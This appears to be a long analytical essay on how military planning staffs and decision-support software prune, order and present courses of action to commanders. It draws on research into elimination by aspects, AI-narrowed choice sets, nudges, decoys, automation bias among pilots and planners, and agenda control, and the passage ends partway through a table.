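Pruning discards plans that somebody has already generated. Each plan existed for a while, on a whiteboard or in a computer's memory, so someone could later score it and work out what was lost by dropping it.

Software that generates COAs leaves far more to prune than a staff that satisfices, stopping at the first acceptable ideas. Some DASH 2 tools produced about 300 solutions per problem, and a commander who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read them. Somebody or something has to cut the list, so it matters which rule is used and who chose it.

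### The five screening criteria

US doctrine requires staffs to check that each course of action (COA) is feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete. A feasible COA fits the time, space and resources available. A planning aid from the Marine Corps Association describes an acceptable COA as one that is worth the cost. A suitable COA accomplishes the mission within the commander's intent. Distinguishable COAs differ significantly from one another, and a complete COA covers who does what, when, where, why and how.

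Feasibility and completeness come closest to being matters of fact. If the upstream ford is two metres deep and the brigade's vehicles can wade through only one metre of water, the crossing isn't feasible, whatever anyone's values. Most cases are less clear. If the engineers estimate a 60 percent chance of bridging the river by dawn, whether a plan that needs the bridge counts as feasible depends on how much risk the staff will accept. That is a value judgment, but it can easily be mistaken for a technical one. Completeness is easy to check, but filling the gaps in a rough plan takes hours, so a staff short of time may drop a promising one only because it is unfinished.

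Acceptability is entirely a value judgment. Two competent officers with the same estimates can disagree about whether a bridge is worth 50 casualties. Suitability depends on how the staff reads the commander's intent. An instruction to keep the bridge intact might or might not rule out a plan with a one-in-ten chance of wrecking it.

A plan fails the distinguishability criterion only when it is too similar to another plan. Planners must then drop one of the two, but the criterion doesn't determine which. They must also judge which differences matter. A logistician may see no difference between sending the same companies over the same ford at midnight and at four in the morning, while an officer thinking about enemy patrols may see two plans.

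Marine Corps University's training lesson *COA War Game* adds a second filter. A COA that meets the five criteria must then meet others set by the commander, which may include limits on casualties, speed, risk and political considerations. In a companion lesson, *COA Development*, the commander specifies these additional criteria before the war game begins.

The commander therefore formally makes the explicit value judgments. But if officers discard a plan while developing COAs because they expect too many casualties, the commander never gets to apply the casualty test to it. Even with a list of criteria, a staff still has to decide what to do when the faster plan would cause more deaths.

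### Pruning inside a battalion planner

Software has to turn criteria like these into numbers. The Swedish planner that Schubert and colleagues built does so for a mechanized battalion facing an enemy advance across Rådmansö, near Norrtälje. It divides the area into 14 "boxes" where fighting could occur and assigns each friendly platoon to one of them. With 16 platoons, there are 14¹⁶ possible assignments, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸.

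With ten platoons there are about 289 billion possible assignments. The ten-platoon test used eight infantry platoons of one type and two tank platoons of one type, so swapping two platoons of the same type changes nothing. That leaves about 21 million distinct assignments. The planner evaluates about 4,500 of these and never generates the rest. Pruning then reduces the 4,500 to the handful that the commander sees.

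The planner starts with 256 assignments spread widely over the possibilities, simulates the battle for each one and scores the result. It then builds new assignments from the ones it has, favouring those with better scores. It does this by moving one platoon to another box, usually a nearby one, or by combining two assignments. It adds each new assignment to the pool and removes the worst one. The search ends when 17 rounds in a row have added nothing to the best 40.

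Pruning therefore also affects which options are generated later. When the planner discards an assignment, it also loses the plans it would have developed from it. It may discard a mediocre assignment early even though two changes would have made it excellent. Starting with a wide spread of assignments and selecting partly by chance reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

What counts as "worst" depends on a formula. The planner minimises

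X = R + 0.2 × (own losses) − 0.1 × (enemy losses)

where R is the enemy strength left to break through, and all three quantities are in units of combat value. Because every unit of enemy strength is either lost or left over, this is equivalent to minimising 1.1R − 0.2B, where B is the friendly strength that remains. Stopping one unit of enemy strength is therefore worth 5.5 units of the battalion's own (1.1 divided by 0.2). A commander with orders to hold at any cost might accept that rate. One who needs the battalion again in two days probably wouldn't, and might prefer assignments that the planner has thrown away. Schubert and colleagues say that stopping the enemy comes first, saving friendly forces second and destroying enemy forces third, but many other weights would fit the same order. The formula is in effect the acceptability test, with the answer filled in beforehand.

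Other screens are harder to spot. If a friendly platoon meets the enemy before it reaches its box, the simulation treats this as an illegal movement, discards the platoon and penalises the plan severely. A plan to ambush the enemy on the road between two boxes has almost no chance of surviving that rule. The simulation ignores terrain and weather, so a plan that is good because of a ridge gets no credit for it. The enemy platoons also follow fixed routes however the fighting goes, so an assignment that does fairly well against many possible enemy moves can lose its place to one that does slightly better against those routes.

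The planner handles the last stage of pruning more carefully. Schubert and colleagues considered showing only the best assignment, but argued that this would leave the commander merely to accept or reject it and might lead some commanders to ignore the system altogether. Because the highest scorers tend to look alike, the planner groups similar assignments into clusters and shows the best from each, which amounts to a software version of the distinguishability test. It measures the distance between two assignments as

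d = 1 − (1 − s/n)(1 − g)

where n is the number of platoons, s is how many of them the two assignments place differently, and g is the gap between their scores as a share of the whole range of scores. Identical assignments are 0 apart.

Two assignments of seven platoons that differ in one placement and by half the range in score are 4/7 apart (1 − 6/7 × 1/2). So are two equally good assignments that differ in four placements. A commander hoping to surprise the enemy would probably see a bigger difference in the second pair. Schubert and colleagues also describe a measure based on placement alone. They preferred the one that combines placement and score because its clusters contain plans of similar quality, which makes good groups easier to find.

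In the test with seven platoons, the planner found 51 clusters and displayed the best ten. Only two of the 51 contained an assignment that stopped the enemy, so a commander who wanted to win had at most two clusters to choose from. The other displayed clusters contained only losing plans. The display marks this with colours, and a near miss may still be worth studying.

### Six courses of action, three menus

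The choice of screen can matter a lot even when everyone agrees on the facts. In an invented example, a staff has six courses of action (COAs) and room for three on the menu.

| COA | Chance of success | Own losses | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 120 | 30 |
| B | 78% | 110 | 28 |
| C | 76% | 115 | 26 |
| D | 70% | 40 | 48 |
| E | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| F | 50% | 10 | 60 |

None of the six options is worse than another on all three measures, so the staff can't drop any of them without weighing success, lives and time against one another.

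If the staff keeps the three COAs most likely to succeed, the commander sees A, B and C, which differ by at most four percentage points in likelihood of success, ten losses and four hours. If it first screens out every COA with more than 50 losses, the commander sees D, E and F. If it first screens out every COA that takes more than 28 hours, the commander sees B, C and E. The first two menus have no COA in common.

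The order of the screens matters because the staff stops screening once it has the three COAs it needs for a briefing. Applying both limits in full would leave only E, whichever came first. But the first limit alone leaves three COAs, so the staff never applies the second. The commander might then choose B, with 110 losses, without learning that the staff had a limit of 50 in mind.

Cutoffs also turn small differences into large ones. COA A is removed for missing the time limit by two hours, even though it has the best chance of success on the list. B would be removed too if a planner raised its estimate from 28 hours to 29, and real estimates of how long a battle will last are surely off by more than an hour.

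The staff could weigh the COAs instead of screening them, but they would still need a value judgment about how much losses matter. If we ignore time and count each loss as λ percentage points of success, A is best when λ is below 1/8, D when it is between 1/8 and 1/2, E when it is between 1/2 and 1, and F when it is above 1. Ranking by success alone is also a value judgment, though it looks neutral, because it sets λ to zero and so gives losses no weight.

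### Elimination by aspects

The psychologist Amos Tversky described this kind of screening in 1972 and called it elimination by aspects. Thaler and Sunstein, in *Nudge*, illustrate it with the search for a home. The searcher drops homes more than thirty minutes from work, then those above $1,500 a month, then those with fewer than two bedrooms. The process ends with either one home or a few "finalists" for the searcher to compare. A staff that screens until three COAs remain is also producing finalists, which the commander then compares.

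Tversky's own model adds chance. *Heuristic Choice Models*, a set of Indiana University lecture slides, explains that the model treats each option as a set of valued aspects. The chooser draws an aspect at random, weighted by importance, drops every option that lacks it, and draws again. Suppose the aspects for the six COAs are at most 50 losses (weight 3), at most 28 hours (weight 2), and at least a 75 percent chance of success (weight 1). If the process stops when three COAs remain, it leaves D, E and F half the time, B, C and E a third of the time, and A, B and C a sixth of the time.

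If the process runs until no remaining aspect separates the COAs, E wins three times out of four, and B and C tie the rest of the time. A, D and F never win, because each passes only one of the three tests. D might be the compromise most commanders would choose if they saw all six.

Researchers can't always tell from final choices alone whether a person screened the options or weighed them. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) proved that the multinomial logit model, a standard statistical model in which people compare whole options with some random error, is a special case of elimination by aspects. Researchers studying how officers decide therefore have good reason to record the process as well as the final choice.

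Mintz, Geva and colleagues (1997), in *The Effect of Dynamic and Static Choice Sets on Political Decision Making*, used a computer program to trace how top-ranking US Air Force officers reached a decision. They proposed that people facing a decision in international politics first screen the alternatives and then select the best of those that remain. They compared fixed choice sets, whose alternatives the officers knew from the start, with changing ones, in which new alternatives appeared along the way.

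The officers used a mixture of strategies. Whether the set of options was fixed or changing significantly influenced both how they decided and what they chose. The experiment is valuable because experiments on senior officers are rare, but the officers screened the options themselves rather than having a staff or a machine do it for them.

Reich, Savary and Kupor (2021), in *Evolving choice sets*, found a similar result in other decisions. Adding alternatives during a decision can change people's preferences even when the final set of options is identical. The effect can go in either direction, so a designer can't simply correct for it.

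Search time matters for a planner that runs during a battle. The Swedish planner took about seven and a half minutes on average to finish a search with ten platoons. Where that is too slow, Schubert and colleagues suggest showing the commander results as they arrive. The commander would get a usable plan sooner but would choose from a changing set, and might pick a different plan than he or she would have from the finished list.

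### The wildfire game

The best evidence that pruning can help, despite the losses described above, comes from *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), which found that people can do much better when a machine removes most of their options.

The researchers recruited 1,600 people online to each play ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, while the fire may spread from the other burning tiles to their neighbours. The aim is to end with as many healthy tiles as possible. The researchers also trained an AI agent on 150,000 simulated games until it played far better than most people.

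In the supported version, the agent scored every burning tile and the software let the player choose only among the better ones. The agent's scores are scaled so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A tile stays available if

score + W ≥ 1 − ε

where ε (epsilon) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets, and W is a small random boost. Ignoring the boost, suppose four burning tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0. With ε at 0.1 the player may choose between the first two, and with ε at 0.2 among the first three. At 1 the player can choose anything, and at 0 the machine has in effect already chosen.

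The number of options therefore varies from one step to the next. The player gets no choice when one tile is clearly the best, but can choose among several when they are nearly as good. A rule that always offered three options would sometimes include a bad one or leave out a good one.

Players did best with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12. With that setting, they lost 29.65 percent fewer tiles to fire than people playing alone and 2.31 percent fewer than the AI agent alone. If unaided players lost 40 tiles on average, supported players would lose about 28 and the agent just under 29. Most of the gain over unaided play came from the machine, and the players' remaining choices added a little more. Straitouri and colleagues tried roughly 40 settings, and the best of 40 will usually look slightly better than it really is. But they found an advantage over the agent at several settings, and a statistical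 test supported it.

The players didn't have to judge when to trust the machine, because the software removed the options that the agent rated badly and left them to use their own judgment on the close calls. With ordinary advice, people have to work out when to follow it and when to overrule it, and they often get this wrong. The method's settings range from full human choice to almost none, so the best setting should do at least as well on average as either the person or the machine alone. If the machine were poor, the tuning would raise ε towards 1.

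To find the best setting, the researchers wrote a search algorithm that tries the middle of each range of ε, abandons ranges that do clearly worse than the best so far, and splits the rest in half. They included the random boost to help this search, because it makes average results change smoothly with ε.

### When the right answer is missing

The game grew out of earlier work on prediction sets, in which software draws up a shortlist of labels for something, such as the object in a picture, and a person has to choose from it. The software gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1. It always keeps the top label and any other that scores at least 1 − λ, where the designer sets λ. If the scores are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 and λ is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2, so the person has to choose between the first two labels.

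Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, point out that a system like this can raise average accuracy and still make some decisions worse. If the right label isn't on the shortlist, someone who would have chosen it without the system has to give a wrong answer. They call this counterfactual harm.

Suppose people working alone identify 70 out of 100 pictures correctly. The shortlist leaves out the right label for 5 of those 70. It includes the right label for 25 of the other 30, and the narrower choice helps people get 15 of those right. Accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, but that average doesn't show the 5 errors the system caused, which people would not have made without it.

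Researchers can't observe the same person labeling the same picture both with and without the system, so they need an assumption to measure harm. The 2024 paper assumes that removing wrong labels never turns a correct answer into an incorrect one if the right label stays on the list. Harm then happens only when the person would have been right alone and the right label is missing. Researchers can count these cases from records of unaided work, and in the example they make up exactly 5 percent of the total.

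Straitouri and colleagues admit that no experiment can verify this assumption, so they offer a weaker one that experiments can test, namely that removing wrong labels never lowers people's average success. The weaker assumption gives only a range for harm. In the example, the lower end stays at 5 percent, and the upper end rises to 30 percent because it adds every case in which the person was wrong alone although the right label was on the list. A designer can then pick settings that keep average harm below a chosen limit. Using data from two studies of real people, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so reducing harm may mean accepting less accuracy.

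The same distinction is useful for plans. A planning system could produce better results on average than a staff working alone, yet occasionally remove the one plan that an experienced commander would have picked and won with. People who judge the system by its average results would approve of it, but those who fought in a battle where it removed the winning plan might not.

### From forest fires to war

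Straitouri and colleagues say their study covers a single "toy" game, and they ask for tests on real tasks. Three differences between the game and military planning matter most.

An enemy can learn which plans a system tends to discard and stop preparing for them. Suppose an attacker can go north or south. A northern attack succeeds 80 percent of the time if the enemy guards the south, and a southern attack succeeds 60 percent of the time if the enemy guards the north. An attack on the guarded side succeeds 20 percent of the time. If the software assumes that the enemy is equally likely to guard either side, it scores north at 50 percent and south at 40, and may drop south. An enemy who works this out will guard the north, and the attacker's chance of success falls to 20 percent. An attacker who chooses at random, going north 40 percent of the time and south 60 percent, succeeds 44 percent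 of the time whichever side the enemy guards. The southern option is therefore worth keeping despite its lower score, because it makes the attacker harder to predict.

Designers could partly fix this by scoring plans against an enemy who responds, and in a single battle the enemy may know too little about the software to exploit it. But the guarantees in the work on prediction sets also depend on future cases coming from the same distribution as past ones, and an enemy has good reason to make them different.

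The second difference is the amount of feedback. The wildfire researchers could compare settings using results from 16,000 games, and one demonstration of their search algorithm was allowed 30,000 trials. A brigade commander may fight a few major battles in a career and never finds out how a discarded plan would have gone. An army could tune ε in simulation instead, but the result would be the best setting for the simulator, and it wouldn't account for anything the simulator leaves out, such as weather.

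The third difference is that the game had an agreed score. The agent, the players and the researchers all had the same goal of saving trees. The six COAs have no agreed score, so the options the rule offers depend on which score is used. If the COAs' chances of success are scaled from 0 to 1, as in the wildfire rule, A scores 1, B about 0.93 and C about 0.87. With ε at 0.1, which worked well in the game, and without the random boost, the commander may choose between A and B. If their losses are scaled the same way, with the fewest losses scoring 1, the same rule and the same ε offer E and F. The rule works equally well with either score, but it can't help anyone decide which to use. That decision determines, before the commander chooses, whether the commander faces about 115 losses or about 15.

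Some military tasks are much closer to the game than campaign planning is. A crew assigning interceptors to incoming missiles makes the same kind of choice many times, can practise it in simulation and largely agrees on what counts as success. Ruling out interceptors that can't reach the target in time would rarely remove a good option, and a shorter list might greatly help a crew with seconds to act. But the enemy could still send decoys designed to make the software score the wrong missile as the greatest threat. A crew limited to the top few choices might spot the decoy but be unable to act on that knowledge.

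## Ordering and presenting options

After pruning, somebody must decide how to present the remaining plans to the commander. One goes first on the slide, one may be labelled "recommended", and one may come with its orders already drafted. Thaler and Sunstein call designing these features choice architecture, and define a nudge as any part of it that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives.

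Rearranging a menu, unlike pruning it, leaves the commander able to pick every plan that was available before, so the best score on the menu stays the same. Only the loss from the commander's pick changes, and it can shrink or grow. If commanders tend to take the first plan, for example, the loss shrinks when the staff puts the best plan first.

Two of the effects below don't fully meet this test, because they require adding a decoy or an extreme option to the menu. They still belong here because the added option matters mainly by changing how the other options look.

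### Position in a list

Elections provide good evidence on how position affects choice because some US states vary the order of names on the ballot. In *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, Miller and Krosnick (1998) studied 118 races in Ohio. Order made a difference in 48 percent of them, and candidates listed first gained 2.5 percentage points on average. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, Ho and Imai (2008) studied California, which randomises its ballot order. They found no detectable effect for major-party candidates in general elections. In primaries, where party labels don't help voters tell the candidates apart, major-party candidates gained one to three percentage points from being listed first.

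Order therefore seems to matter most when people have little else to guide their choice. If a commander has followed the mission analysis and heard a full briefing on three river crossings, listing the bridge assault first probably changes few decisions. But some DASH 2 tools produced 300 solutions per problem. No crew will read to the end of such a list, so software that puts a plan 250th has in practice removed it.

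Position can also carry information. If software sorts plans by quality, the top plan is the one it rates highest, and choosing it may be sensible. An experimenter would have to shuffle the list to separate the effect of position from the value of the advice.

### Defaults and pre-filled orders

A default is what happens if the chooser does nothing. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed. When they had to opt out, 82 percent stayed in. When they had to choose with no default, 79 percent agreed, so many of the people who did not opt in were apparently willing to donate.

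In a headquarters, as elsewhere, people may keep a default because changing it takes effort or because they read it as advice. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) opens with a fictional scene in which an AI fills an officer's screen with drafted strike orders, reassigned air defences and a completed NATO notification form, while a timer counts down from 60 seconds. The strike isn't strictly the default, because doing nothing still means not firing, but approving it takes one click and giving any other order means writing it. If that takes ten minutes, the officer has no time to use the alternatives, even though the system still allows them.

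Some systems go further and act unless a person intervenes, an arrangement known as management by exception. Dekker and Woods explored it with controllers, pilots and dispatchers, who worked through incidents in an imagined future air traffic system. The controllers were in a double bind, because intervening early was appealing but hard to justify, and intervening late meant taking over a situation that was already deteriorating. A commander with a veto over a plan that is already running would face much the same problem.

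People do turn suggestions down. Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32 percent of the suggestions from route-planning software during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, according to Aerospace America. But the software suggested improvements to a route the dispatcher was already planning, so ignoring a suggestion presumably left the dispatcher's own route in place. The acceptance rate might be much higher if the software's route took effect unless someone objected.

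### Decoys

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, had students choose between products such as cars, beers and restaurants, then added a decoy that was worse than one product in every respect but better than the other in some respect. The product that beat the decoy tended to be chosen more often, although a consistent chooser would ignore the decoy. This result is now known as the attraction effect.

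Simonson and Tversky (1992) report in *Choice in Context* that 36 percent of people offered $6 or an elegant pen took the pen. When the researchers added a plainly less attractive pen, 2 percent chose it, but the share taking the elegant pen rose to 46 percent.

A staff could do the same with the six invented courses of action (COAs) from the discussion of pruning. COA D had a 70 percent chance of success, 40 losses and a duration of 48 hours. COA E had a 60 percent chance, 20 losses and 12 hours. The staff could add COA G, with a 65 percent chance, 50 losses and 50 hours. G is worse than D on all three measures, so nobody should pick it, but it might make D look better against E. G could also pass all five of doctrine's screening criteria, because none of them excludes a plan for being worse than another.

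It is doubtful that the attraction effect would work on a real commander. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found that the effect typically disappeared when people tasted drinks or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a number for every attribute. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) found only 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts. *Let's Be Honest about the Attraction Effect* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 2014) replied that the effect requires people to notice that one option beats the decoy, and that it is weaker when they already have strong preferences.

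A decision matrix presents each COA as a row of numbers, much like the experiments in which decoys worked. The students in those experiments are a much poorer guide to how a commander would choose after walking the ground and deciding how many casualties the bridge is worth.

### The middle option

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found that products tend to gain share when they fall between two extremes. In a later experiment by Simonson and Tversky, people split evenly between cameras priced at about $170 and $240. When a third camera at about $470 was added, 57 percent chose the $240 camera and 22 percent chose the $170 one. Among people who chose one of the original two, the $240 camera's share therefore rose from half to 72 percent.

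Simonson proposed that people favor a middle option because it is easy to defend. The effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others, as commanders usually must. COA D is in the middle on both risk and losses when the menu is A, D and E, but E is in the middle when the menu is D, E and F. A staff that wants D can therefore make the commander more likely to choose it by including A, which has an 80 percent chance of success and 120 losses.

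Choosing the middle option can be reasonable if the commander trusts the staff to have covered the sensible range. But staff who expect the commander to choose it can be wrong, as when President Trump chose the reportedly extreme option of killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

### Flight planning with a suggested route

Studies of students choosing cameras are weak evidence of how professionals choose plans. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot had to decide what to do about bad weather on four simulated flights. Software displayed the weather on a map and calculated the time and fuel for up to four routes.

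Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes point by point. In the constraints version, they could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had all of these tools, but it started each flight with a computer-suggested route that avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

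On the first flight, east from Portland, all 30 pilots went north around a line of thunderstorms. Nine of the ten pilots in the constraints group took the computer's route, as did nine of the ten in the automatic group. The sketchers never saw that route. Only two of them drew the same one, and six stayed further from the storm. The sketchers had to choose their next point where the direct line passed close to the forecast storm, which made them ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots saw a finished route on a national map and checked that it looked clear. Both routes were reasonable, so the suggestion did no harm, but it changed what the pilots examined.

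The second flight shows why people want such software. Tailwinds made the northern route around a storm faster, and 19 of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes went north. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which took about 3 percent more fuel and eight more minutes. Three of the ten had not looked at the wind map.

Layton and colleagues chose the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer's suggestion was poor. The software treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe storm cells that could have grown together. One pilot in the sketching group chose that route, as did three in the constraints group and four in the automatic group.

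*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes one design as leading four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That ratio rests on five pilots, four of the ten in the automatic group and one of the ten in the other. If the design made no difference, chance alone would put at least four of those five in the automatic group about 15 percent of the time.

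The constraints and automatic groups provide the best test of presentation, because they had the same tools and differed only in whether the computer suggested a route without being asked. The constraints group's total was three and the automatic group's was four. Most of the gap is therefore between pilots who had to draw every route and pilots whose computer could propose one, so it reflects how options were generated as much as how they were presented.

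The pilots in the automatic group did consider alternatives to the suggested route. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five sketchers and three pilots in the constraints group. Several found the better western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then went back to the eastern route without considering how uncertain the forecast around it was. One later said he preferred the western route. The suggestion had worked as a default that pilots could return to after rejecting the alternative, without first judging it the better route.

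The software's suggestion of the eastern route depended on a second default, its starting settings, which allowed no turbulence and no precipitation. When a pilot changed both to "light", the same software proposed the western route. Whoever set the starting values had therefore largely determined the suggestion. The same would be true of a military planning tool with a starting value for acceptable risk.

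On the fourth flight, both directions were defensible. Seven pilots in the automatic group took the suggested northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference too small to conclude much from.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, combined the 30 pilots with 27 airline dispatchers. They concluded that a suggestion early in a person's own work can significantly affect how that person assesses the situation and evaluates the alternatives. For a military staff, this is a reason to finish mission analysis before asking the software for a plan.

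Layton and colleagues also proposed having the computer show the best route on each side of the storm, so that the pilot would have to compare them. The Swedish battalion planner does something similar when it shows the best assignment from each cluster. Layton and colleagues warned that people may fixate on the routes the computer shows and overlook a better one that it didn't find, which is a risk with any menu.

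### Automation bias among military planners

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion instead of searching and checking for oneself. People may act on a bad suggestion, or overlook something because the software didn't flag it. Layton and colleagues considered labels such as "overreliance" too shallow to guide design, and results from their third flight support this view. Several pilots who accepted the poor route had checked a good deal, but they had checked the wrong things.

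In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested for a similar effect with nine Air Force and nine Army participants. Weasel is a program that lists courses of action an enemy might take. The participants wrote their own lists for three scenarios, sometimes before seeing Weasel's and sometimes after, and two evaluators with Army experience scored the results.

Scores rose overall when participants used Weasel. The 13 less experienced participants improved significantly, but the five experts did not. In one scenario, Weasel's list left out every plan in which the enemy covered all the approaches. Average quality did not fall in that scenario, but some participants repeated the omission. Hayes and colleagues give the number as three in one place and five in another, compared with one person who made the same mistake working by hand. Three of the five who repeated it were experts, so experience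 did not reliably protect against the error.

Four of those five had written their own lists before seeing Weasel's, but this is only weak evidence against the advice to think first and consult the machine afterwards. Participants worked first in two of the three procedures, so chance alone would put three or four of the five in that group, and the experiment is too small to settle the question.

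Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky plan. That may be right for an average score, but in a battle the enemy could be using a plan that the list omits.

The most recent and least controlled military evidence comes from a wargame set in the Pacific, which a team on a US Army War College course played on 18 July 2025. The team used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the instructors discouraged the team from using Donovan at the outset, but the team turned to it as soon as it could. Donovan's first plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw thirty minutes into play, and even then one member replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

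In an exercise earlier that month, by contrast, Army strategists used the same system while drafting a response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the system's first recommendation. But although the group could reject that recommendation, they never brought up Taiwan, which the system had also left out. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and two exercises can't show how often either outcome occurs.

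### Expertise, high stakes and time pressure

Researchers disagree about how well nudges work even on the general public. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average nudged person would score above about 67 percent of people who were not nudged. In *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data to allow for journals' preference for positive results. They estimated an effect of 0.04, which lowers the 67 percent to about 52, and they could not rule out zero.

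Both averages combine the effects of reminders, labels, defaults and many other nudges. Maier and colleagues acknowledged that some nudges may still work, because the effects varied so much. An average near zero is a good reason to distrust a general claim that the arrangement of options controls choice, but it is weak evidence about whether a tired officer will rewrite a drafted order.

The effects of defaults and pre-filled orders seem the most likely to carry over to a headquarters. People accept them partly because doing something else takes effort, and time pressure discourages that effort further, as the time penalty in the CSBA wargames did. An expert commander has better grounds for rejecting a bad plan, but someone still has to draft the replacement. The effect of showing a recommendation early probably carries over too, since experienced pilots changed what they looked at after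 seeing one. However, none of these participants had lives at stake, and high stakes might make people check more carefully if they have time.

The tendency to choose the middle option is harder to predict. Commanders have to justify their decisions, which should strengthen it, but Dhar, Nowlis and Sherman (2000) found in *Trying Hard or Hardly Trying* that time pressure weakened it. An option's position probably matters little when a commander is well briefed on three plans, and a lot when the options are in a long list on a screen. The decoy effect is the most doubtful, because experts tend to have settled preferences, which make decoys fail.

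### A single score beside each option

Many planning tools show a score next to each plan. *Decision Infrastructure for Counterinsurgency* reports that US Army users of one planning tool singled out its numerical measures of utility and risk for each course of action as a key feature. Teams in the CSBA wargames similarly relied on their figure of merit. If three plans are listed alphabetically with scores of 65, 50 and 50, the scores in effect rank them.

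The ranking can depend on details unrelated to the plans. Suppose a tool rates COAs on chance of success and on losses, scales each measure so that the best plan on the menu gets 100 and the worst gets 0, and averages the two scores.

| Menu | Scores | Top plan |
|---|---|---|
| A, D, E | A 50, D 65, E 50 | D |
| D, E, F | D 50, E 58, F 50 | E |

Neither D nor E has changed, but D scores higher than E on one menu and lower on the other because replacing A with F moved the ends of both scales. The formula also favours the middle plan on each menu, so it produces something like the compromise effect before any human sees the options. Even a commander who isn't prone to that effect would choose the middle plan if they trusted the score.

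A designer can stop this by fixing the scales in advance. If success runs from 0 to 100 percent and losses from 0 to 150, E scores about 73 and D about 72 on any menu. But if the loss scale runs to 300, D scores about 78 and E about 77, because each loss counts for half as much. A programmer might choose 300 only because it is a round number large enough for any likely battle.

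## Agenda control

Order, defaults and decoys influence people who compare options imperfectly. They would not affect a commander who compared every plan perfectly, but even that commander would end up with a poor plan if the good ones were missing. Political scientists study this kind of influence as agenda control, the power to influence an outcome by deciding which alternatives people consider and in what order. They developed the theory for voters and legislatures, and only some of it applies to a headquarters where one person decides.

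### What never comes up for decision

The best-known statement of the idea comes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), a book about American democracy, that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." The online notes *Schattschneider* explain that he thought institutions treat conflicts unequally, because organising people around some disputes suppresses others. He called this the mobilization of bias. According to *E. E. Schattschneider*, a handbook chapter about the book, its major contribution was to treat competition for space on a crowded agenda as an essential part of policymaking. "Supreme" may be too strong, since a commander who can dismiss the chief of staff also has a fairly powerful instrument.

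Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed the point in a 1962 article, "Two Faces of Power". Other researchers had studied power by asking who got their way in decisions. Bachrach and Baratz replied that this method misses issues that never reach a decision because somebody has used a community's values or procedures to keep the agenda to safe ones. A political science textbook from SLCC Pressbooks notes that observable outcomes are easier to analyse but draw attention to the obvious and away from subtler kinds of power.

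A headquarters' record of a decision might show that the commander weighed three attacks and chose one, but it would leave out the fact that no officer had drafted a withdrawal, and the reason why.

A withdrawal plan could be missing for two reasons. The chief of staff might have quietly told the planners not to draft one, or the planners might all have learned at staff college that withdrawing is failure. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticised Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate covert control from this kind of general bias. The commander lacks the option in either case. An inquiry could find the chief of staff's instruction, and the commander could cancel it, but nobody can withdraw the bias because nobody issued it.

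### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents a model of agenda control that makes exact predictions. The agenda setter is a local bureau, such as a school district, that proposes a budget to voters who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, they get the reversion outcome, which the law usually fixes in advance and which may be last year's budget or nothing. The bureau wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want.

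The same model applies to a single chooser. Suppose a commander wants to send 4 units of force to a river crossing and considers each unit too many as bad as each unit too few. The staff wants to send 10. The commander can only accept or reject the staff's plan, and rejecting it means no units go.

If x units go, the commander's loss is |x − 4|. Rejection sends 0 units, for a loss of 4, so the commander will accept any x from 0 to 8. The staff wants to get as close to 10 as it can, so it offers 8, which leaves the commander indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Romer and Rosenthal assume that a tied offer is accepted, and they call this assumption unimportant because a setter could break the tie by asking for slightly less.

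At 8, the commander has twice the force he or she wanted and is no better off than with no force. The staff gets all the benefit of the agreement without lying or hiding any fact about the plan it offered.

More generally, if the commander wants c units, rejection yields r units (with r below c), and the act of rejecting carries an extra cost k, the largest offer the commander will accept is

c + (c − r) + k

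and a setter who wants more than that will offer exactly that. Changing one condition at a time gives these results:

| Condition | Units sent |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 8 |
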